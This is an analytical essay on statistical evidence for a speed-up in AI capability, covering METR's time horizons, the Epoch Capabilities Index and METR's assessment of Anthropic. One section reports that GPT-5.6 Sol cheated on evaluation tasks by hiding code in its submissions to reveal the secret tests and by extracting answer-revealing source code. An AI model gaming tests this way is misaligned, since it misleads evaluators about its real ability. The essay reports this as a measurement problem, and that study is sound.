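An interval that is symmetric for the slope becomes lopsided when converted into a doubling time, because a horizon that doubles $b$ times a year has a doubling time of $12/b$ months. The table shows this effect for a slope of 3 doublings a year as the slope becomes less certain.

| Slope, doublings a year | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|
| 3 ± 0.5 | 4 (3.4 to 4.8) |
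| 3 ± 1 | 4 (3 to 6) |
| 3 ± 2 | 4 (2.4 to 12) |
| 3 ± 3 | 4 (2 to infinity) |

The error bar's upper end is long because a doubling time grows without limit as the slope approaches zero. This doesn't mean that the true pace is more likely to be slow than fast. Measured in days, the error bar leaves more room for a slowdown than for a speed-up, but the uncertainty in the slope is equal in both directions.

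The conversion also affects how large a change seems. METR described the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days as about 20% more rapid progress. The doubling time fell by 21%, but the slope rose by 26%, from 2.2 to 2.8 doublings a year.

Bootstrap intervals need not be symmetric around the estimated slope, and METR's are slightly asymmetric. For the trend since 2023, the interval of 107 to 161 days extends 24 days below the estimate and 30 days above it. For the series from 2019, the interval of 166 to 240 days extends further toward faster doubling.

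The estimate of 89 days since 2024 has no reported interval, but we can estimate one roughly from the scatter of the models around the trend. If nine models were evenly spaced over a year and a half, with the scatter of half a doubling used earlier, the slope of 4.1 doublings per year would have a 95% interval of 3.3 to 4.9, or a doubling time of 74 to 110 days. This range includes the 109 days that METR found on the old tasks, and it would be wider if it also counted uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

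### Few long tasks, and few people who finished them

To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model can solve and tasks that it can't. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of one to four hours, and *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) counted only 14 tasks of that length. One of METR's authors responded to a similar criticism in a comment on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, saying that the team had made only as many tasks as it needed for acceptable error bars.

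The new suite increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This lowered the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 to 2.3 times its estimated horizon. But people had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks, and METR relied on estimates for the rest.

The human times are noisy even when METR has measured them. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), 80% of individual timings were within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4. METR takes the geometric mean when several people finish a task, which reduces the noise.

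Noise of this kind tends to inflate the longest times. Among tasks rated at 20 hours, more of the ratings will be overestimates than underestimates, just as the top scorer in an exam was probably a little lucky. The most capable models then get credit for solving longer tasks than they did.

To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons grew and extrapolated backwards to a data set with no noise. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The correction is very uncertain, because doubling the noise sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the horizon. A simpler check, capping all task lengths at eight hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%. Removing the noise barely changed the horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the noise mainly raises the latest horizons and makes the slope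 too steep.

A few tasks can also greatly change a strong model's estimated horizon. METR has published about 15% of its tasks, and leaving those out changes the horizon by 5 to 10% for most models. For Opus 4.6, it falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. This larger drop comes almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR rates at eight hours each. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of these problems, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On three others, success rates rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply good at this kind of problem. At a doubling time of four months, a 40% reduction equals about three months of progress.

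### A curve that depends on its easy end

The S-shaped curve that METR fits to each model's results must also describe tasks that take people a few seconds. It predicts near-certain success on these, but models occasionally fail them. The fit penalises such failures heavily. If the curve gave a 99.9% chance of success, one failure adds a penalty of $-\ln(0.001)$, or 6.9, ten times the penalty for failing a task with even odds. The best fit is therefore a shallower curve, which tends to cross 80% at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one. This is especially so for a model that solves many of the longest tasks, because there is then little data to keep the curve low at long task lengths.

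Oddly, better results on short tasks can lower a model's estimated 50% horizon. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

METR then tried other curves and fitting methods. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR compared the methods by predicting each model's results on task families left out of the fit. A version with the same steepness for every model did best, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model adds more noise than information.

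Until March 2026 the fit also contained a mistake. METR's software applied regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that analysts often use to prevent overfitting. It fitted each model by maximising

$$C\cdot\text{loglik}-\beta^2$$

where $\beta$ is the steepness of the curve, $\text{loglik}$ measures how well the curve fits the results and $C$ was 10. The second term made every curve slightly too shallow. This raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, so it made the trend too steep. On 3 March METR raised $C$ to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible. The correction lowered recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones.

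A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling. If the correction grew steadily from zero at the start of each window to 20% at the end, a rough calculation raises the January estimate of the doubling time since 2024 from 89 to about 93 days, and the estimate since 2023 from 131 to about 137. The mistake's effect was therefore small compared with that of changing the tasks or the starting date.

New tasks made recent progress look faster in January, and the correction made it look slower in March. Most of the other alternatives METR examined, including allowances for noisy human times, would lower the newest horizons further. The lowered horizons would stay within each model's interval, but because these corrections affect the newest models together, they would all bend the end of the trend downward.

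### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol at the edge of the suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the new suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Sixteen hours is the limit of what the suite can reliably measure. At a doubling time of four months, the ends of this interval are 11 months of progress apart.

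A time horizon reported as "at least 16 hours" is hard to use in a trend. Entering it as exactly 16 hours makes progress look slower than it was if the true horizon is longer, and leaving the model out discards one of the most informative points. In the example of nine models over a year and a half, getting the last horizon wrong by one doubling changes the slope by about 0.36 doublings a year.

GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended mainly on how METR scored cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. On one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the secret tests, and on another it extracted source code that revealed the answer.

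| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The first and last figures are at least 4.6 doublings apart, or a year and a half of progress at a four-month doubling time. If Sol were the last of the nine models in the example and the slope were 3 doublings a year under the usual rule, counting Sol's cheating as success would raise the slope to 4.6 doublings a year. The doubling time would fall from 4 months to 2.6, even though the model did nothing differently.

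Each of the three rules has a flaw. Counting cheating attempts as failures can underestimate a model that might have solved the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data on several of the longest tasks, which explains why the interval reaches 11,400 hours. If newer models cheat more than older ones, the usual rule of counting these attempts as failures could also create a false slowdown.

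METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied and partly on the long-term trend. That is reasonable for judging one model's risks, but an estimate that relies on the trend can't be evidence that the trend has continued.

### Equal multiples and unequal gains

Suppose that METR had perfect tasks and exact human times. A constant doubling time would still not have to mean steady progress in ability, because doubling the length of a task may make it much harder at some lengths and hardly harder at others. Nguyen and Fithian examined this with a model of the form

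$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha-\beta f(\log_2 t)$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time $t$, $\alpha$ is the ability of the AI model and $\beta$ is the same for all models. The function $f$ converts human time into difficulty. METR's method assumes that $f$ is a straight line, so each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let it be any smooth curve that never falls and estimated its shape from the results.

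The curve they found is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in the suite is barely harder for AI models than a 2-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. When they tested their curves on task families left out of the fit, the curves on average predicted the results better than a straight line on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models have new horizons outside METR's original intervals.

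A flat stretch of the curve can produce a break in the horizon trend even when ability rises at a constant rate. Suppose that rate doubles the horizon every six months on the straight parts of the curve, and that each doubling of task length adds only a quarter as much difficulty on the flat part. The horizon then doubles every month and a half on the flat part. Growing from 2 to 30 minutes, which is 3.9 doublings, takes about six months instead of almost two years, and then the old pace returns. An analyst would see a sharp speed-up followed by an equally sharp slowdown.

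The leading models crossed this range at about the time growth sped up in 2024. According to Lee, METR's figure was 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024. The flat stretch might therefore seem to explain the faster growth.

Another result in the same analysis makes that explanation less likely. Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the ability scores ($\alpha$), stretched and shifted to fit METR's scale. The scores matched METR's horizons almost exactly ($R^2$ = 0.996), and more closely than the horizons from their own curve did. This is probably because METR's straight line passes through the flat stretch without bending, while each model's position on the line depends on its results across the whole suite. METR's published figures may therefore measure general ability better than they measure the task length at which a model succeeds half the time.

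Stretching and shifting a scale can't bend a straight line. If ability had risen at a constant rate, METR's plot would be nearly straight too, so its steeper slope since 2024 is probably not a product of the flat stretch. The flat stretch would matter more for an analyst who switched to the corrected horizons and looked for a break in those. (The ability scores, like the ECI, have an arbitrary scale.)

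Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth, and their fits don't use release dates. They warn that tasks longer than those in the current suite may not continue the straight part of the curve. When models reach those longer tasks, horizons will appear to grow faster if the curve has another flat stretch there and more slowly if it has a steep one.

### An index that revises its own past

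The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't depend on how long tasks take people, but its past scores also change because Epoch AI fits all models and benchmarks together. When a new model gets an unexpected score on an old benchmark, the estimated difficulty of that benchmark may change, which alters the scores of older models that took it. Adding a benchmark can have the same effect.

The index's scale is fixed by two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so new results that change the estimated distance between them can rescale the whole index. If that distance grew from 0.84 to 0.88 units on the original scale and nothing else changed, the frontier's slope of 0.55 units a year would fall from 13.1 to 12.5 index points a year. The slopes before and after a suspected break would shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio would stay the same. But the revision can distort the ratio if one slope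 comes from an old edition of the index and the other from a new one. Comparing METR's doubling times across task suites has the same problem.

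## Did progress speed up in 2024?

Leading models have improved faster since 2024 than before on the two main measures of AI capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon. Analysts have fitted the change in several ways and mostly agree that there was a speed-up, but they disagree on its date, size and shape, and on whether reasoning models caused it.

### Two lines through the capability index

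Epoch AI tested the ECI for a break using data up to December 2025. To lengthen the series, it accepted older models with fewer benchmark scores, which took the data back to December 2021. Of the 149 models, 17 set a record. Epoch AI fitted two joined lines to these records, tried 5,000 dates for the break and kept the one with the smallest squared error. It then resampled the models to get uncertainty intervals.

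| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Slope before the break, points a year | 8.3 | 6 to 11 |
| Slope after the break, points a year | 15.5 | 13 to 18 |
| New slope divided by old | 1.85 | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024 |

The joined lines also did better than a single line on both information criteria, with an AIC of 43.6 against 48.8 and a BIC of 47.0 against 50.4. They had the lower AIC in 90% of 2,000 resampled sets of records and the lower BIC in about 80%. These percentages indicate how much the result depends on a few models, but not how often a steady trend would produce such a bend by chance, because every resample comes from data that already contain the bend.

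An $F$ test is more informative on that point. The AIC values imply an $F$ of 10.0. The 5% threshold is 4.6 if the date of the bend was chosen in advance and about 9.4 if it was found by searching, according to an approximate calculation for these 17 release dates. The bend is therefore only just significant.

The four oldest records make the evidence look weaker than it is. They rise from 104 for Gopher in December 2021 to 119 for GPT-3.5 in March 2022, and no plausible trend line fits a jump of 15 points in 14 weeks. The scores are also very uncertain, with an interval of 82 to 110 for Gopher. Epoch AI advised caution with scores from before 2023.

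Without these four models, the change is much clearer. The records from February 2024 onwards rise about 16 points a year. A line extending that trend back to March 2023 passes through 112, but GPT-4 scored 126 that month. Even the lower end of GPT-4's interval, 114.6, is above the line. At 16 points a year, the gap between GPT-4's score and the line is more than ten months of progress. The four older records also lie above the line, which is further evidence that progress was slower before 2024.

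Ho and colleagues ran their detection method on the real data as well as on simulations. They estimated a break in April 2024 (March in the caption to their plot), with slopes of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio of 1.95 is just under their detection threshold of 2. Falling just short is weak evidence either way, since the rule misses many true doublings and often gives false alarms. Their result agrees closely with Epoch AI's but isn't independent confirmation, since both analyses fit joined lines to record-setting models scored on Epoch AI's collection of benchmarks.

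### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI published a broader analysis that compared how well different curves predict the performance of models they haven't yet been fitted to. It used the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon on the new task suite, and two indices of its own. One combines results on individual mathematics questions from several benchmarks, and the other uses WeirdML V2, in which models write code for unusual machine-learning problems.

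The eight candidate curves were:

- a single line
- separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which allow both a jump and a change of slope
- joined lines with one bend, used only if BIC ranked them above a single line
- five smooth curves that bend upwards: a line with a logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date

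Epoch AI compared the curves by expanding-window validation. For the ECI, it first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far its predictions were from the scores of models released in the next six months. It then added the later models one at a time, refitting the curves and making new predictions each time. A curve that is too flexible follows the noise in past scores, so it tends to predict new ones badly. Epoch AI decided in advance to use six months as its main forecasting period, but it also tested predictions for the next model alone and for periods of 3, 9 and 12 months.

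To check whether the winning curve depended on a few AI models, Epoch AI repeated the comparison, leaving out one model at a time. For series with a value for every day, it left out successive blocks of 10% of the data. If another curve beat the original winner in at least 5% of these trials, Epoch AI added it to the set of best-performing curves. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

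The ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of a speed-up relative to a single line fitted to data from 2023 onwards. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models performed best across the three. The reasoning models had a one-time jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. But several smooth curves also did well for each measure. The main conclusions were the same for all four ways of preparing the data, including one that used main numbered releases instead of records.

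On WeirdML V2, a single line predicted best, but with so little early data this is weak evidence against a general speed-up.

The three positive results are also weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because they come from many of the same models and the mathematics index shares benchmarks such as FrontierMath with the ECI. All three concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. This suits them to reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI notes that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks that are harder to check.

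Fitting separate lines also relies on hindsight. No reasoning models were available in June 2024, so an analyst at the time could not have fitted a line to them or known that they would need a separate one. The result is better evidence of how the two groups differ than of how well anyone could have forecast the change.

Epoch AI's curves would not provide a fair test for a slowdown, because all five smooth curves can only bend upwards. Only the joined or separate lines could show a gradual slowdown. This matters little for the measures on which a single line predicted poorly because later models scored above it. An analyst looking for a change in either direction would need curves that can bend upwards or downwards.

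### Refitting METR's horizons

Epoch AI also tested METR's time horizons in an earlier analysis and found that growth became 40% faster in October 2024, but it gave no uncertainty interval. Refitting the trend to the 15 record-setting models in Epoch AI's table gives about the same result: the doubling time falls from roughly 6.6 months to 4.6. A line with a bend has an AIC about 5 points lower than a single straight line, but less than 1 point lower than a quadratic.

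Forum users who refitted METR's data found a break about half a year before Epoch AI's date of October 2024. One user dated it to March 2024 for the 50% horizon and April 2024 for the 80% horizon. For both, two lines had a better AIC than a quadratic or a single line. Another refitted the data a few thousand times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the models. The median break date was late April 2024, but the earliest 5% of dates were at or before the start of 2023. The gap from Epoch AI's date may partly reflect METR's change of tasks, which lowered GPT-4's horizons and made progress in 2023 look slower.

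The speed-up is also visible without fitting a success curve. In Epoch AI's table, the average score on METR's tasks rose from 10% for GPT-2 to 36% for GPT-4, a gain of 26 points in 40 months. It then rose from 48% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to 75% for Claude Opus 4.5, a gain of 27 points in 17 months.

### Did reasoning models start it?

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. Epoch AI's best estimate for the date of the break in the ECI is five months earlier, in April, and its interval ends in August. If the pace did change in April, reasoning models can't have started the change.

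But the April date assumes that the lines meet. If the new models caused a sudden jump in September, joined lines could follow it only by starting to climb earlier. The table shows how much this matters by fitting other shapes to the same 17 records, using Epoch AI's way of counting parameters.

| Description | Slope, points a year | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 10.9 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
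| Quadratic | rises gradually from 6 to 16 | 46.1 | 48.6 |
| Joined lines, bend in April 2024 | 8.3, then 15.5 | 43.6 | 47.0 |
| Separate lines, before and from o1-mini | 8.3, then 13.5 after a jump of 4.7 points | 43.0 | 46.3 |

A jump in September fits the data as well as a bend in April, so Epoch AI's interval for the date of the change applies only if the trend lines before and after it meet. The quadratic fits nearly as well, but if the analysis starts with GPT-4, it fits clearly worse than the bend or the jump.

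Even on that assumption, the date of the change is hard to find because no model set a new record between March 2023 and the end of February 2024. If the series starts with GPT-4, a bend on any date in that gap fits equally well, because the line before the bend has only one model to fit.

The non-reasoning models give a better test of the cause. In a later edition of the index, Epoch AI found that the best of them had improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the best reasoning models. That 6-point figure depends heavily on GPT-4, the first of the ten non-reasoning models in the fit. A line fitted to the other nine, released between February 2024 and February 2025, rises by 10.8 points a year, and all nine scores are within a point of it. Extended back to GPT-4's release in March 2023, the line is 10 points below GPT-4's score.

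Models without reasoning were thus already improving quickly in 2024. Reasoning models seem to have added to an earlier speed-up, through a jump in scores and a somewhat steeper slope. Another possibility is that GPT-4 was exceptionally far ahead of its time. If so, progress at the frontier would have looked slow while other developers caught up, and some of the later speed-up would be a return to the normal pace.

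The difference between the two groups is also less clear than their names suggest. Epoch AI points out that developers began using more computing power to run models, more reinforcement learning, and explicit reasoning steps within the same few months. Release dates therefore can't separate the effects of these changes, and a model may have benefited from some of them without being a reasoning model.

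### Could both measures share an artifact?

The agreement between the ECI and the time horizon is weaker evidence of a speed-up if both scales changed at the same time, so that a given improvement counted for more. Many of the benchmarks added since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are strengths of recent models. Newer benchmarks also tend to separate models more sharply, so the same gain in ability produces a larger rise in score. Similarly, METR's suite combines tasks that take people seconds with a different set of much longer ones. As models moved from older tests to newer ones, steady progress could have looked like a speed-up on both measures.

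Sharper benchmarks alone would not have this effect on the ECI, because the fit gives each benchmark its own slope. An artifact could still arise if the benchmarks don't all follow the S-shaped curve the fit assumes, or if the newer ones measure a different mix of skills. The benchmark scores can't rule this out, because the spacing of the scale depends on the assumed curve.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers train for particular benchmarks or report only their best results. They compared benchmarks from 2024 and later that leading developers had reported with others they had not. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. It equals about 3 points on the ECI's scale, while the faster slope had added about 11.5 points by November 2025. Even if the whole difference was real and arose after the break, it would explain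 only about a quarter of the speed-up. The test can't detect a shift in skills that affects both groups of benchmarks equally.

The switch from very short tasks to longer ones in METR's suite could matter because time horizons closely follow raw scores. *How to game the METR plot* found that accuracy on HCAST, the main collection of longer tasks, was enough to predict the steady exponential trend. If HCAST scores rise more with ability than scores on the very short tasks do, the horizon would grow faster once models reached the HCAST tasks.

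But the change of pace also appears among models that were already past the very short tasks. In Epoch AI's table, the horizon was 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and only 6.6 minutes for GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024, although one version in between reached 8.6. It then rose to 19 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The seam can't easily explain why progress was so much faster after April 2024.

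WeirdML V2 is a single benchmark, so adding new benchmarks can't affect its trend. That trend is straight, which is consistent with the speed-up being an artifact, but its history is too short to settle the matter. A shared artifact could have exaggerated the speed-up but is less likely to have produced all of it, because GPT-4 lies far above the later ECI trend and METR's horizons grew little in the year after GPT-4's release.

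### How much faster, and for how long?

Epoch AI's interval for the ECI runs from a 30% increase in pace to a tripling. The 40% increase in the growth rate of METR's horizons is near the low end of that range. Ho and colleagues compared METR's doubling times of 7 months before 2024 and 4 months in 2024, which gives a 75% increase in pace. On METR's newer tasks, the slope since 2024 is 2.2 times the slope since 2019. These figures are compatible with the pace roughly doubling, but much of the difference between them comes from the choice of tasks and starting dates.

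It is also unclear whether the pace rose once or has kept rising. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used a statistical model that estimates each AI model's ability and each task's difficulty together. On results from the new suite, a line, a quadratic, a power law and an S-curve that levels off all fitted the path of ability over time about equally well. With the straight line, the horizon doubled every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

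The models' forecasts differ much more than their fits to the data. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the quadratic in November 2027, while the S-curve almost never reaches it. The analysis didn't test two straight lines joined at a break, partly because its main data began at about the time of the suspected break. Adding older models produced a visible bend that a single smooth curve didn't fit well. A reply from METR's side predicted that the best fits to the whole series since 2019 would be a straight line and a slightly upward-bending power law.

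The faster pace may also be temporary. Popst, commenting on a forum, suggests that developers were scaling up expensive new methods from very low levels. Spending on such a method can grow quickly only while it is a small part of the budget. Popst also argues that the speed-up began at least 18 months before AI coding tools could have noticeably accelerated research, so it is not evidence that AI was already speeding up its own development.

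If Popst is right, the slope should eventually fall as spending on these methods grows more slowly. There is no sign of this yet in the record models through June 2026, which have followed a straight line on Epoch AI's index since September 2024. That is consistent with a lasting change, but also with a temporary one that hadn't ended.

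## Did progress speed up again in late 2025?

Anthropic's models seem to have improved faster from late 2025, while the records on Epoch AI's public index stayed on the same linear trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the models' benchmark scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

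METR published the assessment on 5 November 2026, after its staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, saw data on training compute, and held about 15 interviews. Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### A calculation and a judgement

The scores come from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's data include unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three recent ones, code-named Models 2, 3 and 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

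When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it reported that a line through eight of its earlier frontier models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, rose 13.6 points a year. If the pace before October 2025 was about the same, METR's estimate implies that it increased to about 26 points a year, with an interval of 20 to 38.

A year of data should be enough to detect a change that large. Suppose Anthropic produces eight models a year with a scatter of 2 points, and an analyst fits separate lines to the 19 months before October 2025 and the 12 months after. The slopes would differ by about 12 points a year, or 4.5 standard errors. The ratio of the slopes would have a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 2.5, close to METR's.

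October 2025 is also a year before the end of the assessment, so an analyst could choose it without looking at the scores, to compare the past year with the period before it. If the analyst chose it because the bend looks sharpest there, the test would need the higher threshold for a searched date, and the estimated change would tend to be too large. A difference of four and a half standard errors would probably pass either way, since the threshold for a searched date in the temperature series was about three.

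The analyst's other choices matter more. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses. At 1.1 there is hardly any speed-up. The range shows that the result depends on these choices as well as on the scatter of the models, but it isn't a wider confidence interval, because its ends may come from the least reasonable analyses.

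METR also gave a broader judgement that is easy to confuse with this estimate. Most of the staff on the project came to believe that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. This range is their opinion, formed after seeing the redacted evidence as well as the scores. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within the team. The staff based their judgement partly on the 1.9 estimate, so the two figures don't independently confirm each other.

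METR guesses that the use of AI in research accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a large role in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

### The estimate depends on the models

Anthropic's system card (technical report) for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. The difference is small compared with METR's interval, but the direction of the change is useful evidence.

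Unreleased models can also make the trend steeper without any change in the pace of research. A developer's internal models are often ahead of its public ones, so a series that starts with mostly public models and ends with internal ones will rise faster than one that compares like with like. Suppose the last three of seven models from the year after the break are unreleased. A head start of about 3 points for those three, which is less than three months of progress at the old pace, would be enough to raise the ratio from 1.7 to 1.9. Dating public models by their release and internal ones by the end of their training would also steepen the trend, because it gives the internal models earlier dates.

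Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate of the speedup fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it added other developers' models, and that METR offered two possible explanations for the gap. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. If its 2025 models were more capable than their scores indicated, the old slope was steeper than measured and 1.9 exaggerates the change. With a new pace of 26 points a year, a ratio of 1.4 implies an old pace of 18.5 points a year instead of 13.6.

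The other reading is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make its series the better guide to ability. This would explain the lower ratio only if tuning helped the competitors more before October 2025 than afterwards, or gave them records that Anthropic's models would otherwise have set. A constant amount of tuning would raise the competitors' scores by a fixed amount without changing their slope.

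nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, offers a simpler explanation. On the public index, the speed-up of 2024 was really a speed-up of OpenAI's models, which then led the frontier for a while. Anthropic's models showed no bend that year. Theirs came in late 2025, was about as large, and is visible in the public data without any internal models. Each company's pace therefore roughly doubled once, at different times. The frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice, which would have made it four times as fast as before 2024.

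If this is right, the ratio for all developers together should be lower, because OpenAI's faster models had already made the earlier trend steeper. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies sped up when they began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models, and that Anthropic did so later. Comparing the dates can't establish this, because two bends of similar size can have different causes and, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, the public data for a single developer are sparse.

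### A jump at Mythos or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the line through the eight earlier models, or about five months of progress at the old pace. This could be a level shift, in which Anthropic made a one-time gain with Mythos and then continued at its old pace. A steeper slope could also explain it. If the slope had become 1.9 times as steep in October 2025, a model released six months later would be 6.1 points above the old trend. The Mythos score fits both explanations equally well.

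The two explanations predict different scores for later models. The table takes 13.6 points a year as the old pace.

| Date | Points above the old trend after a jump | Average pace since October 2025 after a jump, relative to the old pace | Points above the old trend with a steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| July 2026 | 5.8 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| October 2026 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 12.2 |
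| April 2027 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 18.4 |
| October 2027 | 5.8 | 1.2 | 24.5 |

After a one-time jump, the estimated speed-up in average pace since October 2025 should shrink over time, because the same 5.8 points are spread over more months, whereas with a steeper slope it should stay near 1.9 times. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 when METR added newer models, which is evidence against a single jump, as thezvi argued. This evidence would be weaker if much of the rise came from internal models' head start over public ones.

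Two jumps within a year would also look like a steeper slope. If Anthropic gained 6 points with Mythos and another 6 with an unreleased model in the autumn, the series would end up about where the steeper slope predicts. Only later models could show whether such gains continue.

A stricter test would drop every model before Mythos and estimate whether the scores of the rest rise by 14 or 26 points a year. With four models over six months, the standard error of that slope would be about 7 points a year, so the test would have only about a 40% chance of detecting the faster pace. At eight models a year, it would reach 80% power after a little over eight months, in December 2026.

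Smaller models provide another check. Claude Opus 4.7 came out after Mythos Preview but was only 1.0 point above the old line, whereas a general change of slope would have put it 6 or 7 points above. Anthropic left it out of its calculation of the speed-up because it did not beat Mythos. That is the usual rule for a series of records, but an analyst who followed only the Opus models would have seen no change by that point. Later Opus models should also rise above the old line if research itself has become faster, but if they stay on it, the gain is more likely to be specific to the Mythos models.

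People drew very different conclusions from Mythos at the time. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converted Mythos's rise on the index into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon in two months. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, that gave Mythos a horizon of 87 hours. The upper end of METR's interval for Mythos was 55 hours, though neither that figure nor the 12-hour starting point was reliable. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus cited a graph on which Mythos was not far off the index's trend. One model is not enough to establish either a large speed-up or a steady pace.

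### A slow start, easy grading and missing evidence

The ratio of the new slope to the old one can be high because the new pace is fast or because the old pace was slow. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal. METR's interval can't account for this because it measures how precisely the data determine the old slope, not whether that slope was typical.

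The AECI also measures mainly tasks that are easy to grade, so it may have risen faster than the models' general usefulness. But METR reports that growth on the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects, and that there are signs some growth rates rose again recently. According to Bot Mutiny, models are also nearing the maximum scores on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the gaps between its newest models, and therefore the new slope, less certain.

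Staff surveys don't settle whether progress sped up again. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these estimates as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought, and because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the company by the same factor.

The redactions affect METR's broader judgement more than its estimate of 1.9. thezvi describes a plot that shows the internal models as separate points, so outsiders can see the shape of the series but not most of the evidence that persuaded METR's staff that the pace had roughly doubled. Bot Mutiny lists what METR could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's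 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other developers go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

METR took no payment for the work, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also doesn't simply adopt Anthropic's conclusions. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

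### What other measures show

If the whole public frontier had started advancing twice as fast in October 2025, the Epoch Capabilities Index should show it clearly. Epoch AI's trend stood at about 152.5 that month and rises 14 points a year. At twice that rate, it would have reached about 178 by early September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month, scored 167, about 2 points above the unchanged trend. The increase from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 works out to 16 points a year.

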